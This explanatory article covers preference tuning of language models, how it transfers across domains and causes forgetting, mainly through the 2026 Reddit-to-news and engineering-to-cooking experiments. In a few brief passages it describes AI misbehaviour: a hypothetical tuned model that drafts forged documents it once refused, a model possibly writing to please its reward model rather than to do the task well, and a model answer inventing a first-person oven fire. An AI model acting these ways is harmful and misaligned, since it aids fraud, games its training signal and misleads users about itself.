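# How preference-tuned language models break on new kinds of input and forget earlier behaviour

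## How preference tuning works and what can fail on new inputs

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from judgements of which answers are better. People, or another language model, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Developers use preference tuning to make models more helpful, give them a particular tone and teach them to refuse harmful requests. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT.

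Every set of comparisons covers some kinds of input and leaves out others. For example, a developer may have comparisons of forum-post summaries but none of news-article summaries. The source domain is the kind of input that the comparisons cover, and the target domain is the different kind on which people later use the model. The difference between the two is a distribution shift. A model that scores well on the source domain can write in the wrong style on the target domain, fail to end its answers, or lose abilities it had before. This is largely because the training objective measures the model only on source inputs.

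### Tokens, answers and the order of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the four tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.216. Products over hundreds of tokens become very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Some, including Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) in *ORPO*, also divide the sum by the number of tokens so that a long answer does not count as improbable merely because it is long.

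Every answer ends with an end-of-sequence token. The model learns this token's probability as it does any other token's, so a model that gives it too little probability keeps generating text. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, the probability of at least some others must rise.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B,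 which has gone through the later training stages, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. The loss (the quantity that training minimises) is still the one for next-token prediction, but the text now consists of example answers to requests, from which the model learns the form of question and answer. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the examples and has no penalty for bad answers. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on a public set of dialogues, using only the answers that people had chosen. The probability of the rejected answers rose as well, because the model had learned to write dialogue, including the kind people had rejected.

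Preference tuning trains a model on whole answers, teaching it both what to write more often and what to avoid. Lambert describes its effect as largely on style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. If that is right, style is the first place to look for problems when a tuned model receives unfamiliar input. Lambert also says that RLHF generalises far better across domains than fine-tuning on example answers, but this comparison doesn't show how much performance either method loses between a narrow source domain and a distant target. Many current recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

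### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Classic RLHF starts by turning the comparisons into a scoring function. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts this chance at

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

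where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices with this formula and then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the model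 may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) adds that a model trained only to maximise reward may stop writing grammatical text.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation has four steps.

The objective has an exact solution. Rearranged, it becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is the reweighted reference itself:

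$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. The last step is to replace the ideal model $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

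$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average runs over the comparisons in the data set $\mathcal{D}$, and $h_\theta$ is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. DPO raises the implicit reward of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The update is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can improve while the chosen answer becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

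The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the reference model before the loss levels off. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, so that the ratio between them is four times its original value. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 80 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives only about 53 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent would require a ratio roughly a million times its original value. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert adds that in DPO the data set and the chosen $\beta$ determine the final distance in advance, whereas online reinforcement learning measures it on each new batch of answers.

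### Other methods, offline and online

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for classic RLHF. The language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and PPO uses the scores to update the language model in small steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the clipping rule that removes the incentive for large updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is similar, but it samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. This avoids training a second network to estimate the expected score.

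Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, adds a term to the SFT loss that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate preference stage.

DPO, KTO and ORPO are normally offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers, while PPO and GRPO are normally online methods, which train on answers the model writes during training. The formulas don't require this, and Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a version of PPO on fixed data. As training proceeds, fixed answers become less representative of what the model would write. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, one using a fixed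 stock of answers and the other using fresh samples. They performed about equally early on, while the model still resembled the one that had written the stock, but the version with fresh samples did better later.

Much of the research on new inputs uses DPO. In his lecture, Lambert lists several open models from late 2025 whose developers used DPO or a closely related method, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. He thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models. Results on DPO therefore apply more to open models and small-scale tuning than to the largest companies' products.

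### What the objective leaves open

Every formula above averages over prompts $x$ from the data set $\mathcal{D}$. When the data set covers one domain, the loss is an average over that domain only. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) explicitly write the DPO, KTO and ORPO losses as averages over source data. Two models that give the same probabilities to every answer in the training pairs have the same DPO loss, even if one writes a sober summary when given a news article and the other writes a joke.

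The KL penalty pulls the tuned model back towards the reference model's earlier behaviour, but it is averaged over training prompts, so it directly limits how far the model moves only on source inputs. This remains true in online training, because although the answers are new, the prompts and the comparisons used to train the reward model still come from the source domain.

The model's behaviour on target inputs depends on how it behaved before tuning and on how the changes carry over. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that improves its summaries of forum posts also alters its summaries of news and, to some degree, its answers to questions about chemistry. Developers often want this, because they cannot collect comparisons for every request a user might make. But the formula does not guarantee that the general lesson (cover the main points) will carry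 over rather than the local one (sound like a forum post). In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported a first test suggesting that models trained with DPO generalise about as well as those trained with PPO, and they called for more comprehensive study.

### Three kinds of failure

Researchers use the words "brittleness" and "forgetting" for several different things, and the remedies are not the same. The three examples below are invented.

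The first kind of failure is broken style on target inputs. Suppose a telephone company tunes a model on comparisons of short, cheerful chat replies to customers, and a clerk then uses it to draft a letter to the family of a customer who has died. The letter gives the correct steps for closing the account, but in two breezy sentences with an exclamation mark. A test that checks only the facts would miss this failure.

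A model can also do worse on the source task than it did before the last training stage. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on good summaries of discharge notes, and doctors prefer its summaries to the reference summaries in 60 cases out of 100. The hospital then adds preference tuning on the same kind of notes to improve the summaries, and the figure drops to 45. The distribution of prompts has not shifted, so the cause may be a poor reward model or unstable training. The hospital would notice the drop only if it tested the model both before and after preference tuning.

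The remaining kind of failure is the loss of abilities from earlier training stages, which is what "catastrophic forgetting" usually means. For example, a law firm might tune a model on comparisons of legal memos and find that it can no longer write simple computer programs that run, and that it now drafts forged documents it would previously have refused to help with. Its memos may still be excellent, so the firm has to repeat the old tests to find the damage. It should preferably compare the results item by item, because an average can hide losses on some questions behind gains on others.

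*DeepSeekMath* measured such a loss, although in continued next-token training rather than preference tuning. A model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 25.0 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, after training on code. After a further stage on mathematics it solved 12.2 per cent, the same as before the code training. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage gave a score of 29.3 per cent. The order and mixture of the data therefore mattered a great deal, at least for a small model.

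### Win rate and generalisation gap

Open-ended writing tasks seldom have a single correct answer, so researchers compare answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, such as a human-written summary. Karouzos and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the win rate on the source domain minus the win rate on the target domain.

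The gap between a model's win rates on the source and target domains means little without the win rates themselves. Suppose that a judge compares 200 answers in each domain. Model A wins 160 times on the source domain and 100 times on the target domain, or 80 and 50 per cent, a gap of 30 points. Model B wins 104 and 98 times, or 52 and 49 per cent, so its gap is only 3 points, but it is slightly worse than Model A on the target domain. Model C wins 90 and 100 times, or 45 and 50 per cent, a gap of minus 5 points. If Model C's source win rate was 60 per cent before the last stage, the negative gap partly reflects lost performance on the source domain.

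A model may also score lower on the target task because the task is harder or its reference answers are better. In the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a 29-point gap between its scores on summaries of forum posts and summaries of news before any tuning. Only a change from that initial gap can be evidence against a training method.

Most recent studies use a language model instead of people to judge outputs, and its verdicts depend on its instructions. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a PPO model. GPT-4 chose the DPO summaries in 47 per cent of cases when it was instructed to judge which summary better covered the important points, and in 54 per cent when it was also instructed to consider which was more concise. Human judges chose them in 58 per cent. Changing the wording reversed the winner, so small differences in win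 rate deserve little weight. A judge whose instructions leave out the conventions of a domain may also approve an answer that a regular reader in that domain would find plainly out of place.

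## Summarisers trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles

Studies of preference tuning repeatedly use one transfer test. Researchers train a model to summarise Reddit posts, then have it summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and count how often a judge prefers its summaries to the published ones.

The Reddit data consists of long posts whose writers added a short summary under the heading TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). In 2020 a team at OpenAI collected human comparisons between summaries of such posts. The news data pairs articles with the highlights their publishers printed beside them, and has no human comparisons. Both domains call for a short summary, but they differ in length and style. A Reddit post is often a first-person account of a personal problem, while a news summary usually has a formal tone and puts the main facts first.

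### Results from 2023

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues took two models trained to summarise Reddit posts, one with DPO and the other with PPO, and tested them on news articles. The models wrote summaries at two sampling temperatures, which set how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with the published highlights. It preferred the DPO model's summary in 36 per cent of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31 per cent at 0.25, and the PPO model's in 26 and 23 per cent. On Reddit posts, the win rates at temperature 0 had been about 61 per cent for DPO and 57 per cent for PPO. Both therefore fell by 25 points or more, and DPO's lead grew from about 4 points to 10.

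We can learn little about preference tuning from the size of that fall, because Rafailov and colleagues reported no news score for the model after SFT alone. The fall may have come from the preference stage, from the SFT stage before it, or from the news highlights being harder to beat than the Reddit summaries.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used fine-tuned OPT and LLaMA models to compare SFT alone with full RLHF and with best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several answers. GPT-4 judged the outputs against reference answers for summarisation and general instructions, on both the training distribution and unfamiliar ones. RLHF's answers were less varied than SFT's, but RLHF generalised better, particularly when the test inputs were further from the training inputs, and the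 paper reported a larger generalisation gap for SFT. If RLHF's advantage in generalisation holds more widely, the SFT stage may cause much of the failure when a model does badly on news after RLHF. The study used online RLHF, so the result doesn't cover DPO.

### The design of the 2026 study

Karouzos and colleagues tested five preference methods (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO) on the same transfer from Reddit to news. They also tried several ways of preparing a model for news without comparisons of news summaries. Their tests on cooking questions and harmful requests produced different patterns.

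They started with two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, so that they could see the effect of every later stage. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, which makes it easier to check whether the model was already trained on the test material. The training data consisted of 92,000 Reddit comparisons and 287,000 news articles with their highlights. The Reddit posts averaged 310 tokens and the articles 760.

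All the training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. Each stage made a single pass through its data. The SFT stage used Reddit summaries, news highlights or a mixture of both, and the preference stage then used only Reddit comparisons. The exception was pseudo-labelling, where both stages used training pairs for news supplied by a stronger model. For DPO, KTO and ORPO, Karouzos and colleagues also ran a version without SFT.

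Two versions of the paper give different settings. The earlier one lists a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.000001 for DPO and a weight of 0.01 for PPO's KL penalty. The later one lists values ten times as large for both. The summarisation win rates are the same in both versions, so at least one version must list the wrong settings.

### The judge

GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, compared each output with the reference summary. Karouzos and colleagues put the two summaries in random order, because model judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first.

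The judge has to choose the summary that better covers the most important points without irrelevant details. Its instructions describe a good summary as precise and concise but don't mention tone, so the news win rate is a better measure of content and length than of broken style. The printed instructions also call the text a "news article" and include no version for Reddit posts. If the judge received the same wording in both domains, it may have favoured newslike summaries of Reddit posts too.

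Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge's choices with people's, but only on question answering. They took 60 pairs of answers from each of two forums, one on engineering and one on cooking, and asked three volunteers per forum which answer in each pair was more helpful. The judge agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with one another. Leaving out ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62 to 80 per cent of pairs, and the volunteers agreed with one another on 69 per cent in engineering and 77 per cent in cooking.

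Raw agreement looks more impressive than it is when one of the two verdicts is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. One volunteer in the engineering set agreed with the judge on 72.5 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.23. Solving for $p_e$ shows that chance would have produced agreement on about 64 per cent. Kappa between the judge and the volunteers ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, and kappa among the volunteers was only 0.25 and 0.30. The judge and the volunteers were both noisy in judging helpfulness. This check did not cover news summaries. Rafailov and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues did test judges against people on summarisation, but they used GPT-4 as the judge.

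### Win rates on Reddit and on news

The table gives the main results in per cent. An arrow separates the SFT stage from the preference stage, which used Reddit comparisons unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | OLMo, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
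| Reddit SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| News SFT | 66.20 | 54.90 | 11.30 | 39.58 | 38.24 | 1.34 |
| Mixed SFT | 61.56 | 57.31 | 4.25 | 41.50 | 40.40 | 1.10 |
| Reddit SFT → DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
| Reddit SFT → KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 | 1.24 |
| Reddit SFT → ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 | 13.27 |
| Reddit SFT → GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |
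| Reddit SFT → PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| Mixed SFT → DPO | 87.72 | 68.50 | 19.22 | 87.78 | 66.90 | 20.88 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, SFT only | 95.70 | 83.37 | 12.33 | 75.16 | 70.54 | 4.62 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, SFT → DPO | 95.79 | 78.50 | 17.29 | 80.16 | 72.26 | 7.90 |

The DPO row in the paper is easy to misread because Karouzos and colleagues list the run with Reddit SFT first for DPO but second for KTO and ORPO. Reddit SFT followed by DPO gave the figures shown here, 89.87 on Reddit and 58.09 on news, and the paper's text also attributes the 89.87 to that run. DPO applied directly to the pretrained model gave 85.17 on Reddit and 38.29 on news. The SFT stage therefore added only about 5 points on Reddit but about 20 on news, even though its examples also came from Reddit.

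Before any fine-tuning, Llama was much worse at summarising news articles than Reddit posts. Reddit SFT raised its news score by 20 points, and mixed SFT raised it by another 21 without lowering its Reddit score. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the initial weakness to the conventions of news writing, which the pretrained model does not follow unless it has been trained on examples. OLMo did not have this weakness, so the explanation may apply only to Llama.

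After Reddit SFT, a preference stage on Reddit comparisons raised Llama's news score by a further 22 points with DPO, 23 with GRPO, 24 with PPO and 15 with KTO. ORPO lowered the score by slightly less than one point. For Llama, the benefits of four of the five methods therefore transferred from Reddit posts to news articles, which agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found for online RLHF and extends it to DPO. The earlier version of the 2026 paper contains the claim, in a heading, that offline methods peak on the source domain and "fail to transfer" under shift. In this experiment, that claim fits ORPO but not DPO, whose news score rose from 36 to 58.

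DPO and PPO finished 1.6 points apart on news, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO 10 points ahead. The two studies used different models, judges and sampling settings, so their absolute numbers aren't directly comparable. But the order of the methods isn't stable enough to support a general claim that either method performs better on news.

### PPO's loss on the source task

Llama's Reddit win rate fell from 59.57 after SFT to 44.30 after PPO, slightly below the pretrained model's 44.97. PPO therefore removed the whole benefit of SFT on the task it was training the model to do, while the news score rose by 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the fall to the model forgetting, during reinforcement learning, what SFT had taught it about summarising Reddit posts.

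This counts as forgetting, since further training took away something the model could do before. Models usually lose an old skill while practising a new one, but here the prompts in the PPO stage were Reddit posts as well. PPO trains on a reward model's scores, not the judge's verdicts, so the language model may learn to write summaries that the reward model scores highly and GPT-5-nano rates poorly. GRPO also trains on reward-model scores and gained 3 points on Reddit, so a poor reward model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

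PPO's effect on Llama's Reddit score depended heavily on the SFT data. PPO lowered the score from 66.20 to 45.10 after news SFT, but raised it slightly, from 61.56 to 62.50, after mixed SFT. OLMo gained between 5 and 7 points on Reddit from every start. Reddit scores fell in two of the six combinations of model and human-written SFT data. Karouzos and colleagues report one figure per combination, without repeated runs, so we can't tell whether mixed SFT protects a model from this kind of forgetting or whether two of the PPO runs went badly.

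Another PPO figure is in doubt. For PPO on pseudo-labelled news, the text of the earlier version gives Llama a Reddit win rate of 31.87, but the results table gives 71.87. The text's point about failures of online reinforcement learning is based on the lower figure. If the table is right, the model scored 10 points higher on Reddit than on news, and there was no such failure.

### Limits of the generalisation gap

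Llama scores about the same on news articles whether it is trained with GRPO (58.78) or DPO (58.09), although its generalisation gap is much smaller with GRPO (3.79 points against 31.78). Of the 28-point difference between the gaps, 27.3 points come from DPO's higher score on Reddit posts. These figures give developers no reason to prefer GRPO for summarising news alone, and a good reason to prefer DPO for summarising both kinds of text.

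The gap widens whenever the source score rises by more than the target score, even if both rise a lot. Between the pretrained Llama and the model after Reddit SFT and DPO, the Reddit score rose by 44.90 points and the news score by 42.13, so the gap grew by only 2.77 points. Nearly all of DPO's 31.78-point gap was already present in the pretrained model. By contrast, PPO's gap is negative, partly because of better news summaries and partly because of an undesirable loss on Reddit.

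A zero gap is also the wrong benchmark for this pair of data sets, because a model can do better on Reddit than on news without being fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Llama after news SFT had seen none in fine-tuning, yet it won 66.20 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 54.90 per cent on news. It also did better on Reddit than the model trained on Reddit summaries. Overfitting to Reddit cannot explain this gap. More likely, the Reddit references are easier to beat, which is plausible because people dashed them off at the end of their own posts, or the judge scores the style of news highlights higher in both domains.

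OLMo also had small gaps, but because it learned very little that the judge could detect. After Reddit SFT and DPO, its gap was −0.96, the closest to zero among the five source-only preference runs. But its Reddit score was 40.74, about a point below the pretrained model's, and its news score had risen by less than 3 points. When OLMo started from mixed SFT instead, it scored 87.78 on Reddit and 66.90 on news after DPO. The gap was wider, at 20.88 points, but the news score was 25 points higher than in the Reddit SFT run.

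Comparing a model's target win rate before and after a given stage is a more direct way to answer the practical question. The source win rate is still needed, because it is the only one of these figures that shows a loss like PPO's.

### News examples in the SFT stage

A developer who has no preference comparisons for news can still add news summaries to the SFT stage. Replacing Reddit SFT with mixed SFT raised the news score after DPO from 58.09 to 68.50 in Llama and from 41.70 to 66.90 in OLMo, with the same Reddit comparisons as preference data. These were the best news scores for either model without a teacher.

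Karouzos and colleagues also tested the order of two SFT stages on Llama. The model scored 67.23 on Reddit and 56.40 on news when trained on news first, but 61.00 and 35.22 when trained on Reddit first. They conclude that early training on news gives the model a stable sense of the style, and that training on news last damages the summarising skill it learned on Reddit.

Compared with the single-stage results, these runs look less like forgetting than like a second stage that failed to take effect. News SFT alone had given 66.20 and 54.90, and Reddit SFT alone had given 59.57 and 36.07. Adding the other dataset as a second stage changed none of these scores by more than 1.5 points, so the first stage almost entirely determined the scores in both orders. If late news training had damaged an earlier skill, the Reddit score should have dropped, but it rose slightly. The finding that news should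 come first may still hold.

Llama's scores after DPO also depended on the training stage just before it. When DPO directly followed SFT on news, Llama scored 67.83 on Reddit and 56.82 on news, both within 2 points of its scores before DPO. With a stage of SFT on Reddit in between, it scored 91.88 and 65.56 after the same DPO training. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Reddit stage brings the model back to the kind of text in the comparisons before DPO begins. One reason to expect this is that DPO measures every change against the reference model, and the comparisons are more informative when they concern summaries that this model might plausibly have written.

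Other runs in the same study fit that account poorly. DPO on the pretrained Llama, with no SFT at all, raised the Reddit score by 40 points. In OLMo, DPO raised the score from 39.58 to 91.00 when it directly followed news SFT, but had no such effect after Reddit SFT. DPO directly after news SFT had barely changed Llama's score. Of the eight DPO runs on Reddit comparisons in the main results for the two models, five ended between 85 and 91 per cent on Reddit, and three stayed within 2.5 points of where they began. A gradual influence of the SFT data would be unlikely to produce such a split. It seems more likely that training worked in some runs and failed in others, and the uncertain learning rate makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would largely settle the question.

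### Pseudo-labelling

In pseudo-labelling, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies the missing training signal for the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has about nine times as many parameters as the models in training. The procedure was as follows:

1. The teacher receives a news article with an instruction to write a summary that is accurate, comprehensive, well structured and suitably concise.
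2. It writes three candidates at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Every candidate that isn't empty becomes a chosen answer, and the published highlights for that article become the rejected answer.
4. SFT trains on the chosen answers alone, and each preference method uses the chosen and rejected answers in its usual way.

No person compares any summaries in this procedure. It rests on the assumption that the teacher always writes better summaries than the news outlets.

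Training on the teacher's summaries gave the highest results in the study. With SFT, Llama reached 83.37 per cent on news, against 57.31 for mixed SFT on human summaries. OLMo rose to 70.54 with SFT and 72.26 with DPO. None of the preference methods improved on SFT in Llama, where the news scores were 83.01 for KTO, 82.38 for ORPO, 80.19 for GRPO, 78.50 for DPO and 61.42 for PPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating the teacher, and the rejected answers added little or nothing.

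The improvement could come from the better teacher or the more suitable domain, so Karouzos and colleagues ran a control to separate the two. DPO reached 58.09 per cent on news when trained on human comparisons from Reddit, 62.88 with the teacher's answers on Reddit posts, and 78.50 with the same teacher's answers on news. By this estimate, the teacher accounts for about 4.8 of the 20.4 points gained and the change of domain for about 15.6. This is the study's best evidence that the subject matter of the training data, and not just its quality, limits what a model can do on new inputs.

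The amount of data mattered much less. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the Llama training with roughly 29,000 of the 287,000 pseudo-labelled articles. On news, SFT scored 83.68 with the smaller set and 83.37 with the full set, DPO 77.08 and 78.50, KTO 84.38 and 83.01, and ORPO 82.58 and 82.38. The smaller set has fewer examples than the Reddit comparisons, so its size cannot explain the advantage over training on Reddit. Using a smaller set also saves developers money, since generating several hundred thousand summaries with a large model is expensive.

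The scores are partly circular, because the judge compares a model's summary with the published highlights, and pseudo-labelling trains the model to prefer the teacher's summaries to such highlights. In a check on 200 pairs from the news data, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary to the highlights 96.5 per cent of the time, so a model that copies the teacher well is almost guaranteed to score well. Karouzos and colleagues take this result as confirmation that the synthetic pairs carry a sound signal. It shows that the teacher meets the judge's criteria, but not that people who read the news would choose the same summaries. The human check did not test this. The highlights are short notes for someone about to read the article, so a judge that looks for coverage may undervalue them.

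The gain also comes with less varied summaries, since the tuned models tend to fit unrelated articles into one template. Karouzos and colleagues warn that the student model can also inherit the teacher's errors and biases.

They conclude more broadly that the way a developer adapts a model to the target domain often matters more than the choice of preference method. The DPO results support this. Changing the data moved Llama's news score from 58 to 78, while switching from DPO to GRPO or PPO moved it by less than 2 points. The choice of method could still make a large difference, since ORPO's news score after Reddit SFT was 24 points below PPO's.

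### A related comparison on another model

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) independently compared most of these methods under a different shift. They trained LLaMA-7B, an older model, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on general instructions and safety data. One of the unfamiliar test sets was a summarisation set of 1,311 Reddit examples. The study does not repeat the Reddit-to-news test, because it used Reddit summarisation for testing rather than training.

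Janiak and colleagues scored several qualities separately, including factual accuracy. On the Reddit summaries, they measured it with a classifier that detects claims the post doesn't support. On the other unfamiliar instructions, they used a model to judge whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as the reference. DPO and KTO preserved factual accuracy best under shift, SFT preserved it worst, and ORPO shared several of SFT's weaknesses. ORPO also did poorly, and DPO also beat SFT, in the Llama results on news. DPO and KTO are both offline methods, so their strong results are further evidence against the idea that offline training inherently transfers badly.

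Janiak and colleagues compared the judgements of a model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with those of expert annotators. The two agreed on 81 per cent of 1,920 question-and-answer pairs overall, but on only 63 per cent when the question was which answer was more concise. This bears on the news scores because conciseness is one of the two qualities that GPT-5-nano's instructions named for a good summary. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a higher win rate may reflect style or brevity rather than accuracy. If so, two summarisers with the same score on news could differ considerably in how far a reader can trust them.

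## Cooking questions answered like engineering problems, and news summaries written to one template

A win rate shows how often a judge preferred a model's answers, but not why. When Karouzos and colleagues read some of the outputs, they found two stylistic faults that the scores mostly didn't reflect. Models tuned on engineering questions explained cooking in terms of heat and fat, and summarisers trained on a stronger model's answers used the same stock phrases for unrelated news articles.

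### From engineering questions to cooking questions

The first fault appeared in a test with two Reddit forums, AskEngineers as the source domain and AskCulinary as the target. Each post in the data has two replies and a label showing which one people preferred. The models and training stages were the same as in the summarisation experiments. GPT-5-nano compared each generated answer with the preferred human reply and picked the more helpful one. Its instructions didn't mention cooking, engineering or tone.

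The table gives some of the win rates in per cent. DPO used engineering comparisons except in the last row.

| Training | Llama, engineering | Llama, cooking | OLMo, engineering | OLMo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 54.59 | 61.37 | 60.67 | 57.34 |
| Engineering SFT | 60.74 | 60.08 | 61.30 | 64.35 |
| Engineering SFT → DPO | 60.73 | 61.45 | 60.25 | 57.53 |
| Cooking SFT → DPO | 59.29 | 64.69 | 60.21 | 58.15 |
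| Pseudo-labelled cooking, SFT → DPO | 72.76 | 75.52 | 63.59 | 65.27 |

After SFT and DPO on engineering data, Llama's generalisation gap was −0.72 points. No question-answering run with either model had a gap of more than 8.3 points in either direction, whereas the largest gap in summarisation was almost 47. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the judge rewards clarity and directness, which carry over from one forum to the other.

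The small gaps also reflect how little the judge's scores changed. Llama's cooking score was 61.37 before any tuning and 61.45 after both engineering stages, and DPO moved its engineering score by only 0.01. OLMo, however, gained 7 points on cooking from engineering SFT and lost nearly all of them in DPO, even though its final gap was only 2.72.

### The turkey question

In the printed example, a cook asks why recipes put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey. The cook guesses that the vegetables stop the dripping fat from smoking, and wants to know whether string beans would work instead.

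The pretrained Llama's answer is that the vegetables flavour the gravy. After engineering SFT and DPO, the answer is that they keep the bird from sticking and protect its underside from burning. Without them, according to this answer, juices would run onto the oven floor, make smoke and perhaps start a fire. The answer even includes a first-person claim to have had such a fire. When the same DPO training follows SFT on a mixture of both forums, the answer is about stock, gravy and herbs.

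Karouzos and colleagues call the second answer an engineering persona because it treats cooking as a physical process to manage. The label fits the answer's focus better than its vocabulary, which is ordinary kitchen language. The cook had also mentioned smoke and fat in the question. A version of Llama with cooking SFT before DPO also wrote about water content and moisture moving through the meat, so physical explanations aren't unique to the engineering-trained model.

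The example also can't show which stage produced the voice. All four tuned models had gone through DPO, so there is no answer from a model with engineering SFT alone. SFT could well be the source, since it trains a model to imitate the replies directly.

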